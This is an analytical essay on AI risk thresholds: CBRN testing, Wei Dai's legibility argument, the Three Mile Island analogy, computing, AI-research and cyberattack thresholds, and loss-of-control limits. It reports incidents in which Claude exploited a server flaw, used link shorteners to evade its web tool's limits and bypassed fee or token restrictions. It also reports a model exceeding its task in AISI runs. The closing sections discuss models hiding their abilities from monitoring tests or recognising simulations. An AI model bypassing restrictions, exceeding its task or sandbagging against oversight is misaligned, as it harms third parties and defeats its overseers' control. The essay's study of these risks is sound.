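Some evidence also supports Amodei's hope in 2023 that work on nearer risks would serve as practice. Anthropic built its scaling policy and its habit of outside review mainly around misuse. The same policy then prompted Bowman and colleagues to write a report on sabotage, which METR reviewed. Although the biology did not carry over to sabotage, Anthropic kept the habit of writing down an argument and inviting criticism.

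### Does a pass become permission?

No large developer has a written policy of approving a model just because it has passed its CBRN tests. OpenAI, for example, also has thresholds for cyberattack and AI self-improvement. The premise is more accurate if it refers to whatever tests a company has, since Google accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of its thresholds. CBRN tests are among the most developed of these, so they probably provide much of the reassurance.

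A focus on CBRN could do harm even with excellent tests, if Wei Dai's 2025 argument about legible problems applies to it. If leaders hold a model back only until the problems they understand are solved, solving each one brings the release forward and leaves researchers less time for the obscure problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Dai thinks it would be better to make obscure problems legible, and considers this almost as good as solving them. Dai's essay is not about weapons, but one reader who had recently been thinking about CBRN threats reported caring slightly less about them after reading it.

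The argument depends on how likely the company is to delay release until the biological problem is solved, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an obscure problem gives a new model a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an unsolved biological problem adds an independent 5% chance. If the company would release the model regardless, solving the biological problem lowers the total risk from 24% to 20%. But if the company would have waited for a solution, and the delay would have given researchers a 30% chance of solving the obscure problem, then solving the biological problem early raises the total risk from 14% to 20%. With these figures, an early solution does more good than harm only if the chance that the company would have waited is below 40%.

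Many of Dai's readers thought the chance was low. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, solving legible problems is straightforwardly useful, because companies would not have delayed deployment anyway. The false-assurance complaint also becomes weaker, since passing a test does not cause a release if the company would have released the model after failing it.

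Another reply is that work on legible problems may be a prerequisite for work on less legible ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, who worked on making current models follow human wishes partly to learn how to align much more capable ones. Someone who skipped the easier problem might never acquire the skills for the harder one. Dai responds by asking whether there are still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. For CBRN, the argument for doing legible work first is strongest where the skills are general, such as securing model weights or measuring whether a safeguard holds up against determined attackers.

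Other readers disagreed about whether obscure problems deserve the extra attention. One suggested that a problem probably won't lead to catastrophe if people have discussed it for years and nobody has clearly described how it could. This would justify the focus on pathogens, since how they could cause a catastrophe is clear. But a description can be missing because few people have tried to write it, and the reader proposed recording how much effort people had put into writing one for each problem.

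One critic thought Dai had the mechanism wrong and that progress on legible problems often makes obscure ones worse. The critic's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes models more pleasant to use but may also teach them to give answers that merely look good. This version of the argument does not depend on leaders waiting for anything. The argument applies less to a separate biological filter, which blocks answers without changing the model that produces them.

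Companies' behaviour only partly fits either side. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models for which they could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities, but only with extra safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic paused releases of advanced models for a much broader reason than any CBRN threshold covers. Most of these disagreements don't undermine Dai's most practical suggestion, which is to persuade decision makers that there are probably important problems they don't understand, so that they stop treating a clean result on the familiar ones as sufficient.

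### Three Mile Island and the large pipe

Nuclear safety is a case with a known outcome. Before 1979, American regulators and reactor designers concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could identify, a sudden break in a large pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. They studied this accident thoroughly and designed emergency systems to handle it.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began with much smaller failures. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They also concluded from another instrument that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and much of the reactor's core melted.

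President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission's report that October criticised a preoccupation with large-pipe accidents, and the attitude that anyone who could control those need not worry much about lesser ones. A large break happens so fast that machines must respond, but a small leak develops slowly, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening. Preparing for large breaks had therefore not prepared people for small ones. The same type of valve had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

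This closely resembles the neglect argument. Experts chose a vivid worst case that they could analyse, prepared well for it and were too reassured by the result. A company that carefully checks its models for biological knowledge could make the same mistake about a model that causes harm through a series of small, confusing actions.

However, the safeguards intended for a large break worked better in the small one than the argument would predict. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, and the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The weak point was the operators' understanding, so the closest parallel in AI is the people who interpret test results and decide how to respond.

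Reactor engineers also had complete designs and could have analysed small leaks with existing methods, whereas nobody can yet write a similar list of the ways a highly capable AI system might fail. And a single accident cannot show how often a focus on the worst case goes wrong, since nobody hears about the accidents it prevents. American regulators kept the large-pipe rules after the accident and added better operator training and more systematic study of minor incidents.

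### One attacker and one weapon

Some specialists think the focus is too narrow even for someone who cares only about weapons. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) begin with Casagrande's test tubes and argue that policymakers and companies learned too narrow a lesson from them. They write that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and pays much less attention to states and organised groups, and to chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

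Hersman and Nelson's main technical point is that a test for one of these weapons is a poor proxy for the others. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so a model that can't help with one could still help with the other. Yet some companies publish the results of pandemic tests without explaining whether the same models could help with chemicals or explosives. Hersman and Nelson also think the smaller threats could provide early warning, because someone who experiments with AI and explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack.

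Hersman and Nelson blame secrecy for part of the problem. Governments hold classified intelligence about attackers, while companies know what their models can do and how suspicious users behave. Because neither has all the information, they recommend partnerships in which staff with security clearances can see both sets.

Their article is a short opinion piece and contains no count of tests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds cover experts and well-funded teams, and the Axios report shows that Anthropic had looked at least a little at chemical weapons. But Anthropic's September report strongly supports the complaint about attackers. The people in its five biological cases were working scientists, several with state support, while Anthropic's older safeguards were aimed mostly at novices. The report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software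 for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

The label "CBRN" can make testing seem broader than it is when most of it concerns biological risks. Companies may still have chosen the right priority. The case for starting with pandemics has always rested on severity, and a pandemic could kill far more people than a guided rocket.

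*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) questions whether the evidence justified the focus on biology. It reviews two threat models. In one, a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning, and in the other, a specialised biological tool helps design something harmful. The paper judges the research on both to be immature and often speculative, and concludes that the models then available posed no immediate risk.

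Peppin and colleagues found four published studies of language models: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and tests by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge it. None showed a clear benefit over the internet alone. Three of the four involved the same contractor, Casagrande's firm Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues found no experiment that connected better information to the later stages of an attack, such as laboratory work. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps and paying more attention to AI models built for biology.

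The four studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic has since reported that its models exceed expert scores on several biological tests, sometimes in the experts' own specialities. Active Site's trial with 153 novices has begun to test whether information helps people do laboratory work, though without a clear result. Four of the paper's thirteen contributors also worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that would bear the cost of strict rules. The paper's criticism of the threat models is still useful, because a high score on a quiz is weak evidence of success at the stages that follow.

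Peppin and colleagues' standard of evidence supports better research on every risk, but it gives companies no particular reason to move their effort from biology to the general danger. In early 2025, that standard would have been even harder to meet for loss of control than for biology.

### What the incidents of 2026 can show

By the end of 2026, there was much more evidence about how people misuse models and what models do without permission, a large part of it from Anthropic.

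The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report all involved research that could have peaceful or harmful uses. In one, a platform that resold access to AI models served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The classifier blocked their requests for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, so the platform began sending such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a scientist spent weeks planning work on bird flu, but the filters on stronger models restricted the scientist to two weaker ones. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The other two cases involved the toxin researchers.

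Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), said nobody could tell from Anthropic's report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens are ordinary public health threats, and scientists may hide their location simply because they want the best tools. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but noted that no US policy required it to check for such risks.

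A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what Claude had done during tests and everyday work at the company. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)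 reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The most serious-looking figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had concluded that this model did not cross the company's higher weapons threshold. Both findings can be correct, because a weapons test reveals little about a model's other behaviour.

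Totals of such cases depend heavily on how people looked for them, so they are a poor guide to which danger is producing more. Anthropic selected its five biological cases as notable examples. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These figures measure different things, and neither is the number of dangerous projects. The count of break-ins rose from three to four because staff happened to find transcripts that the first search had missed.

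The conditions differ as well. Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and a hacking task, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The biological cases come from people using Claude with its safeguards in place. Their number can fall because fewer people are trying, because the filters discourage them, or because they have switched to another company's model, as the virologists' platform did.

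Small incidents are also a weak guide to large ones. A model that evades a fee has shown that it will sometimes work around a restriction, but not that it would try to seize power. Similarly, a scientist who hides a location has not shown any wish to start a pandemic. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If a certain kind of catastrophe had a 1% chance each year, the chance of four years without one would be about 96%. At 20% a year, it would still be about 41%. This applies equally to pathogens and loss of control, so a company cannot tell from a few quiet years which of the two deserves more of its effort.

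Repeated tests under fixed conditions would be more informative than incident counts. If the institute ran the same 43 trials on each new model, on an isolated network, it could learn whether models were becoming more or less likely to exceed their instructions. The models might recognise a test they had seen before, so the institute would have to keep changing the details without changing the difficulty.

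## Thresholds for cyberattack, AI research and general capability

Lawmakers already have one kind of rule that applies to a model regardless of which harms people fear from it, a limit on the computing power used to train it. Thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control could also cover routes to catastrophe that nobody has described. A threshold for cyberattack covers only one route, but it is a useful second example, after biology, of how a danger becomes a regulatory target.

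### Computing power

Biden's 2023 order, whose definition of a dangerous model left room for unlisted threats, set reporting thresholds based on computing power. According to the text in the Federal Register, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 28 hours, and the order's general threshold in about 12 days.

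These limits let officials hear about a model before it exists, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power training will take before it starts. Officials also need no theory of how the model might cause a catastrophe. A model cannot change how many operations its training took, whereas it may deliberately fail a test it recognises.

The number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's ability, and it gets worse as methods improve. Anthropic's policy includes an example in which better methods make training three times as efficient every year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below California's limit, and a year later it would fall below the EU's limit too. If regulators leave a limit unchanged, they will miss a growing number of capable models, but if they lower it they will also catch many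 harmless ones. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total, or by distilling a stronger model.

The lower limit for biological data closed one gap, since a small model trained on DNA sequences might be dangerous in a way that a small chatbot is not. But officials could write it only because they had a particular danger in mind. A general limit determined who had to report, but until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to include the results of any tests for several familiar dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

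The order's limits were provisional, and the Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace them and keep them up to date. Used like this, computing power is an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, but someone still has to decide what to look for.

### Automated AI research

The threshold for AI research is the closest thing in company frameworks to a threshold for general capability. An AI system that did most of a company's research could lead to every dangerous ability arriving sooner, including those that have no threshold. Karnofsky used the AI research threshold partly as a proxy for AI that could do research by itself in other fields.

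Three companies have thresholds of this kind. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording for OpenAI and Google, and Zinner describes Anthropic's July 2026 version.

| Company | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model causes a whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Google | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past |
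| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI plausibly causes much of a doubling in the rate of progress |

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of methods might each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

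Cotra (2026) extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has diminishing returns. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need four to nine times as much labour to start with, and perhaps ten times by now because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that AI may be supplying most of a company's effective research labour by the time overall progress has doubled, in which case the threshold would give a late warning.

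It is also hard to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data in autumn 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

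Anthropic's limit of two lies well inside that range. In August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the figure was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The range is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, but a company with a strict limit would have to treat the two numbers differently.

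Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that the missing information could help other developers move faster. Developers also keep some biological results secret, but they do so to avoid helping attackers. In AI research, the evidence an auditor needs is also what a competitor would most like to see. An auditor with full access can still check the company's conclusion, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.

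In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It relied on forecasts because, by the time a new model's scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work behind that model. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But it has not published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

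Anthropic's plans at this threshold are mostly internal. It intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. These measures address the danger more directly than its pause in releasing new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported 20 days after the filing, because a company can stop selling a model and still use it to build the next one.

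### A break in the rate of progress

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold that outsiders could check in three steps without seeing a company's secrets. A company would cross it if a model sped up AI progress to five times the usual rate for at least three months.

The first is to put a number on progress. They chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can take in harder ones as models master the old ones. The second is to find the usual rate from a fixed period in the past, such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed because a baseline that rose along with progress might never show a break, however fast progress became. The third is to compare a company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier:

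rate = (new score − old score) ÷ years between the releases

If this is at least five times the baseline rate, the company has crossed the threshold.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored about 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. That 16-point gain works out to about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, measured between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. The newer rate was therefore 2.66 times the baseline, well short of five times.

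The ratio depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Against Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before, it rises to 3.29, and a one-point error in one score would move it to 3.66. The three-month minimum gives some protection against such noise, but it also gives companies a reason to delay release. If a model gained 25 points in three months, the ratio would be about 6.1. Releasing the same model a month later would lower it to 4.6. Anterola and colleagues suggest using the date when training finished, with outside audits where companies do not publish it.

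The proposal sets its threshold at a factor of five so that it uses a minimum OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all implicitly accepted. Five times the usual rate for three months and twice the usual rate for a year both produce one extra year of progress, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can be equivalent. But the proposal would catch only the first case. A company that doubled its rate of progress for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever reaching a factor of five. The top of METR's range for Anthropic, a factor of three, would not trigger the proposal's threshold either.

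The formula cannot show why progress sped up either. A company might have just bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress calls for more caution whatever its cause, because defences against weapons and cyberattacks have less time to catch up. That is a good argument for a general threshold, but it weakens the link to automated research.

The proposal measures how fast AI is progressing, not how capable it already is, so a model could become able to cause a catastrophe at the usual rate of progress without triggering a warning under the rule.

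### What METR's time horizons show about measuring progress

The first step, quantifying progress, is the hardest. An index can show that one model is better than another, but ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent as much improvement as ten near the top.

METR's *time horizon* uses a more natural unit, hours of human work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

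A tenfold yearly increase doesn't break the trend if the doubling time stays the same. For measures that grow exponentially, Anterola and colleagues compare rates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line and gives a ratio of one. The result depends on the baseline. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of METR's plot. Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time is only 1.1 times as fast as that, but nearly twice as fast as growth with a seven-month doubling time. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so moving the baseline by a year could change the result.

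Tests also become less useful as models improve. In May 2026, Anterola and colleagues rejected time horizons for their own proposal because METR had only a few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR has since added longer tasks, but people have to attempt them to show how long they take, which is slow and expensive when a task takes days.

Many of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that required more judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so the time horizon may overstate how much of AI research a model can do.

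*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has long warned about this gap. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals a computer cannot score.

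The proposal uses only the rate of change, so an error in the level need not matter. If real-world ability were always a thirtieth of the measured time horizon, both would double at the same time. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the measured rate would also be too high.

One measure can also show a break in a trend when another does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about such a case. OpenAI's data on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, showed a break, but two indexes of what models can do did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If a company could pick its measure after seeing the results, it could decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

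Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models could show a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are counted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. The difference matters because a single jump might come from one larger model, while a lasting increase in the rate of progress would be more likely if each model were helping to build the next. Outsiders who see only released models may be unable to tell which has happened.

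The proposal is still easier to check than the companies' own wording, since anyone can repeat the calculation with published scores. It would work better if someone independent chose the index and baseline in advance and had access to unreleased models. But it would then lose much of its original appeal, which was that outsiders could apply it without the companies' help.

### What a limit on loss of control would need

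To set a measurable limit on loss of control, a regulator would have to specify the test conditions, what behaviour counts as a failure and how often it may happen. For example, a model might have to complete 3,000 simulated research jobs, with the same permissions it has at the company, without once disabling its monitoring or copying its own weights. Two teams running that test would probably agree on the result.

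If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be one in a thousand, so a company that gives its models a million jobs a day could have as many as 1,000 failures daily. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. If they detected only half of the failures, they would need about six million.

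Even that many trials would be uninformative if the model could detect that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's August risk report adds that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. It also distinguishes misbehaviour that appears everywhere from misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Context-specific misbehaviour might never occur in a test, regardless of the number of trials.

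A regulator could instead set a minimum standard for the safeguards. It could require a company's monitoring to catch at least 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts that engineers tell a model to make. No one would need to measure what the model is inclined to do. But a model that hid its best methods during the exercise would make the monitoring look better than it was, so testers would still need evidence that the model had tried its hardest.

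In the November essay, Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model also depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. No test of a model's behaviour covers these conditions. Inspectors might check the first two, but the third depends on the company, so two companies with identical models could pose very different risks.

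On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office described a planned "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The call sets an aim but provides no test for meeting it, because people can mean very different things by control. Suppose AI systems write all of a company's code and design its next model, and an employee approves each change after a few seconds. One inspector might say the employee is in control because nothing happens without approval, while another might say nobody is, because the employee does not understand the changes.

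Anthropic warned its investors of a similar problem. The filing Zinner quotes says that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" so completely that no group of people could easily understand or control them. An agreed aim is still useful, since countries that disagree about the aim are unlikely to agree on a test. Disclosure and independent checks could also give countries the evidence they would need to write one.

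### Cyberattack as a second case of selection

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had 60 days to create classified tests for whether a model's cyber capabilities made it a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

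Biden's order listed weapons and evasion of human control alongside cyberattack. Under Trump's order, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Classifying the tests prevents developers from training a model to pass them, but also prevents the public from checking how good the tests are. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

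The government also used compulsory measures. On 12 June, seven weeks before the deadline for officials to define a covered model, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed the company to restore them on 1 July. The Congressional Research Service links the action to advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers have to guess what level of capability will lead the government to restrict a model.

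Officials may have chosen cyberattack for several reasons. One possibility is that they were responding to demonstrated ability, which would fit the strong test results that came before the order. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, though neither model faced active defenders.

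The timing better fits a response to demonstrated ability than to a famous disaster, since the breach at Hugging Face that led OpenAI to revise its rules came after the order. But a test result can also be a vivid story, especially when it describes a machine breaking into a company by itself. Practical interests may also have mattered, since the order directs agencies to assess how models could help with their own defensive and offensive operations, and the National Security Agency leads the work on the tests. Agencies with cyber experts would notice cyber dangers first, much as biosecurity specialists noticed biological ones.

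Anthropic's policy is evidence that targets don't simply follow what models can do. In version 2.2, Anthropic warned that automating sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but added that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present." It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either, and two months later its model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but its policy has no cyber threshold that commits it to particular safeguards.

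OpenAI kept its cyber thresholds. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI initially announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, as companies had been unable to rule out their lower biological thresholds a year earlier. But testers could soon do much more to resolve the doubt about cyberattack.

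In December AISI tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a new simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately left a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

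The test was limited because AISI turned off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on easy challenges involving real software and hardware was 63 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Both also did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the tasks are for a model.

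Simulated break-ins still provide far better evidence than anyone has for biological weapons, because they involve the same actions as real ones and harm nobody. Anterola and colleagues used AISI's earlier network to propose a minimum threshold for cyberattack.

Turning these results into expected harm is still difficult. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a model increased the damage by 1 per cent, it would add $5 billion a year using the worldwide estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure. A limit of $1 billion would therefore forbid the model only if regulators used the worldwide estimate.

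Anterola and colleagues also adjust expected harm for who can use a model. In an invented example, if public access would add $4 billion a year in expected harm, and restricting the model to trusted customers would cut its misuse to a fifth, the expected harm would fall to $800 million. The model could then pass the same limit under restricted access that it would fail under public access. A cyber threshold can therefore affect how a model is released as well as whether it is released.

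According to The Decoder, AISI thinks skill at cyberattack is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A sharp rise in cyber test scores might therefore be an early sign of other abilities that depend on long, independent work. It would be a poor guide to whether a model intends to use those abilities, since people tell the model to attack in these tests.

### Two models with opposite abilities

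Suppose a large Californian developer trains two models, using 2 × 10^26 operations for each. Model A fails every test of weapons capability but can automate most AI research. Model B can guide a novice through making a biological weapon but cannot help with AI research. Neither is unusually good at cyberattack.

| Rule | Model A: automates AI research | Model B: helps with weapons |
|---|---|---|
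| Computing limits in California and the EU | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's policy | AI-research threshold, if progress doubles or the model could replace research staff | Lower weapons threshold |
| OpenAI's framework | Self-improvement threshold, after several months of much faster progress | High biological threshold |
| Google's framework | AI-research threshold, once progress has accelerated | CBRN threshold |
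| Proposed limit on the rate of progress | Only at five times the usual rate for three months | Not triggered |
| California's list of catastrophic risks | Only if it also evades control or commits serious harm by itself | Listed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not covered | Not covered |

The computing limits cover both models but cannot distinguish between them. The other rules mostly treat model B as dangerous because of what it could do, but they treat model A as dangerous only after something has happened, such as months of faster progress. The main exception is Anthropic, which is willing to act on what it expects to happen.

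The timing matters because the developer might never release model A. Many of the safeguards for model B apply when customers get access, but model A would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside the company. Officials would learn about the model from the summaries of internal risks that California requires, but those summaries would not limit its use.

In practice, model A would probably also be good at cyberattack, if AISI is right that this skill comes with autonomy and programming ability. The executive order might then cover it for a different reason, its skill at cyberattack. Its low weapons scores would also be less reassuring than a simple chatbot's, because a system that can run experiments on AI models is more likely to recognise when it is being tested.

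Model B is easier to contain than model A. A developer can use a filter to block most of the dangerous questions put to model B, but there is no similar filter for model A, because the dangerous work is the work the company wants it to do. The developer could also use model A to build a successor with model B's abilities, but model B could not help build model A. A working threshold for AI research would therefore give some warning of weapons abilities, whereas a weapons threshold would give no warning of AI research abilities.
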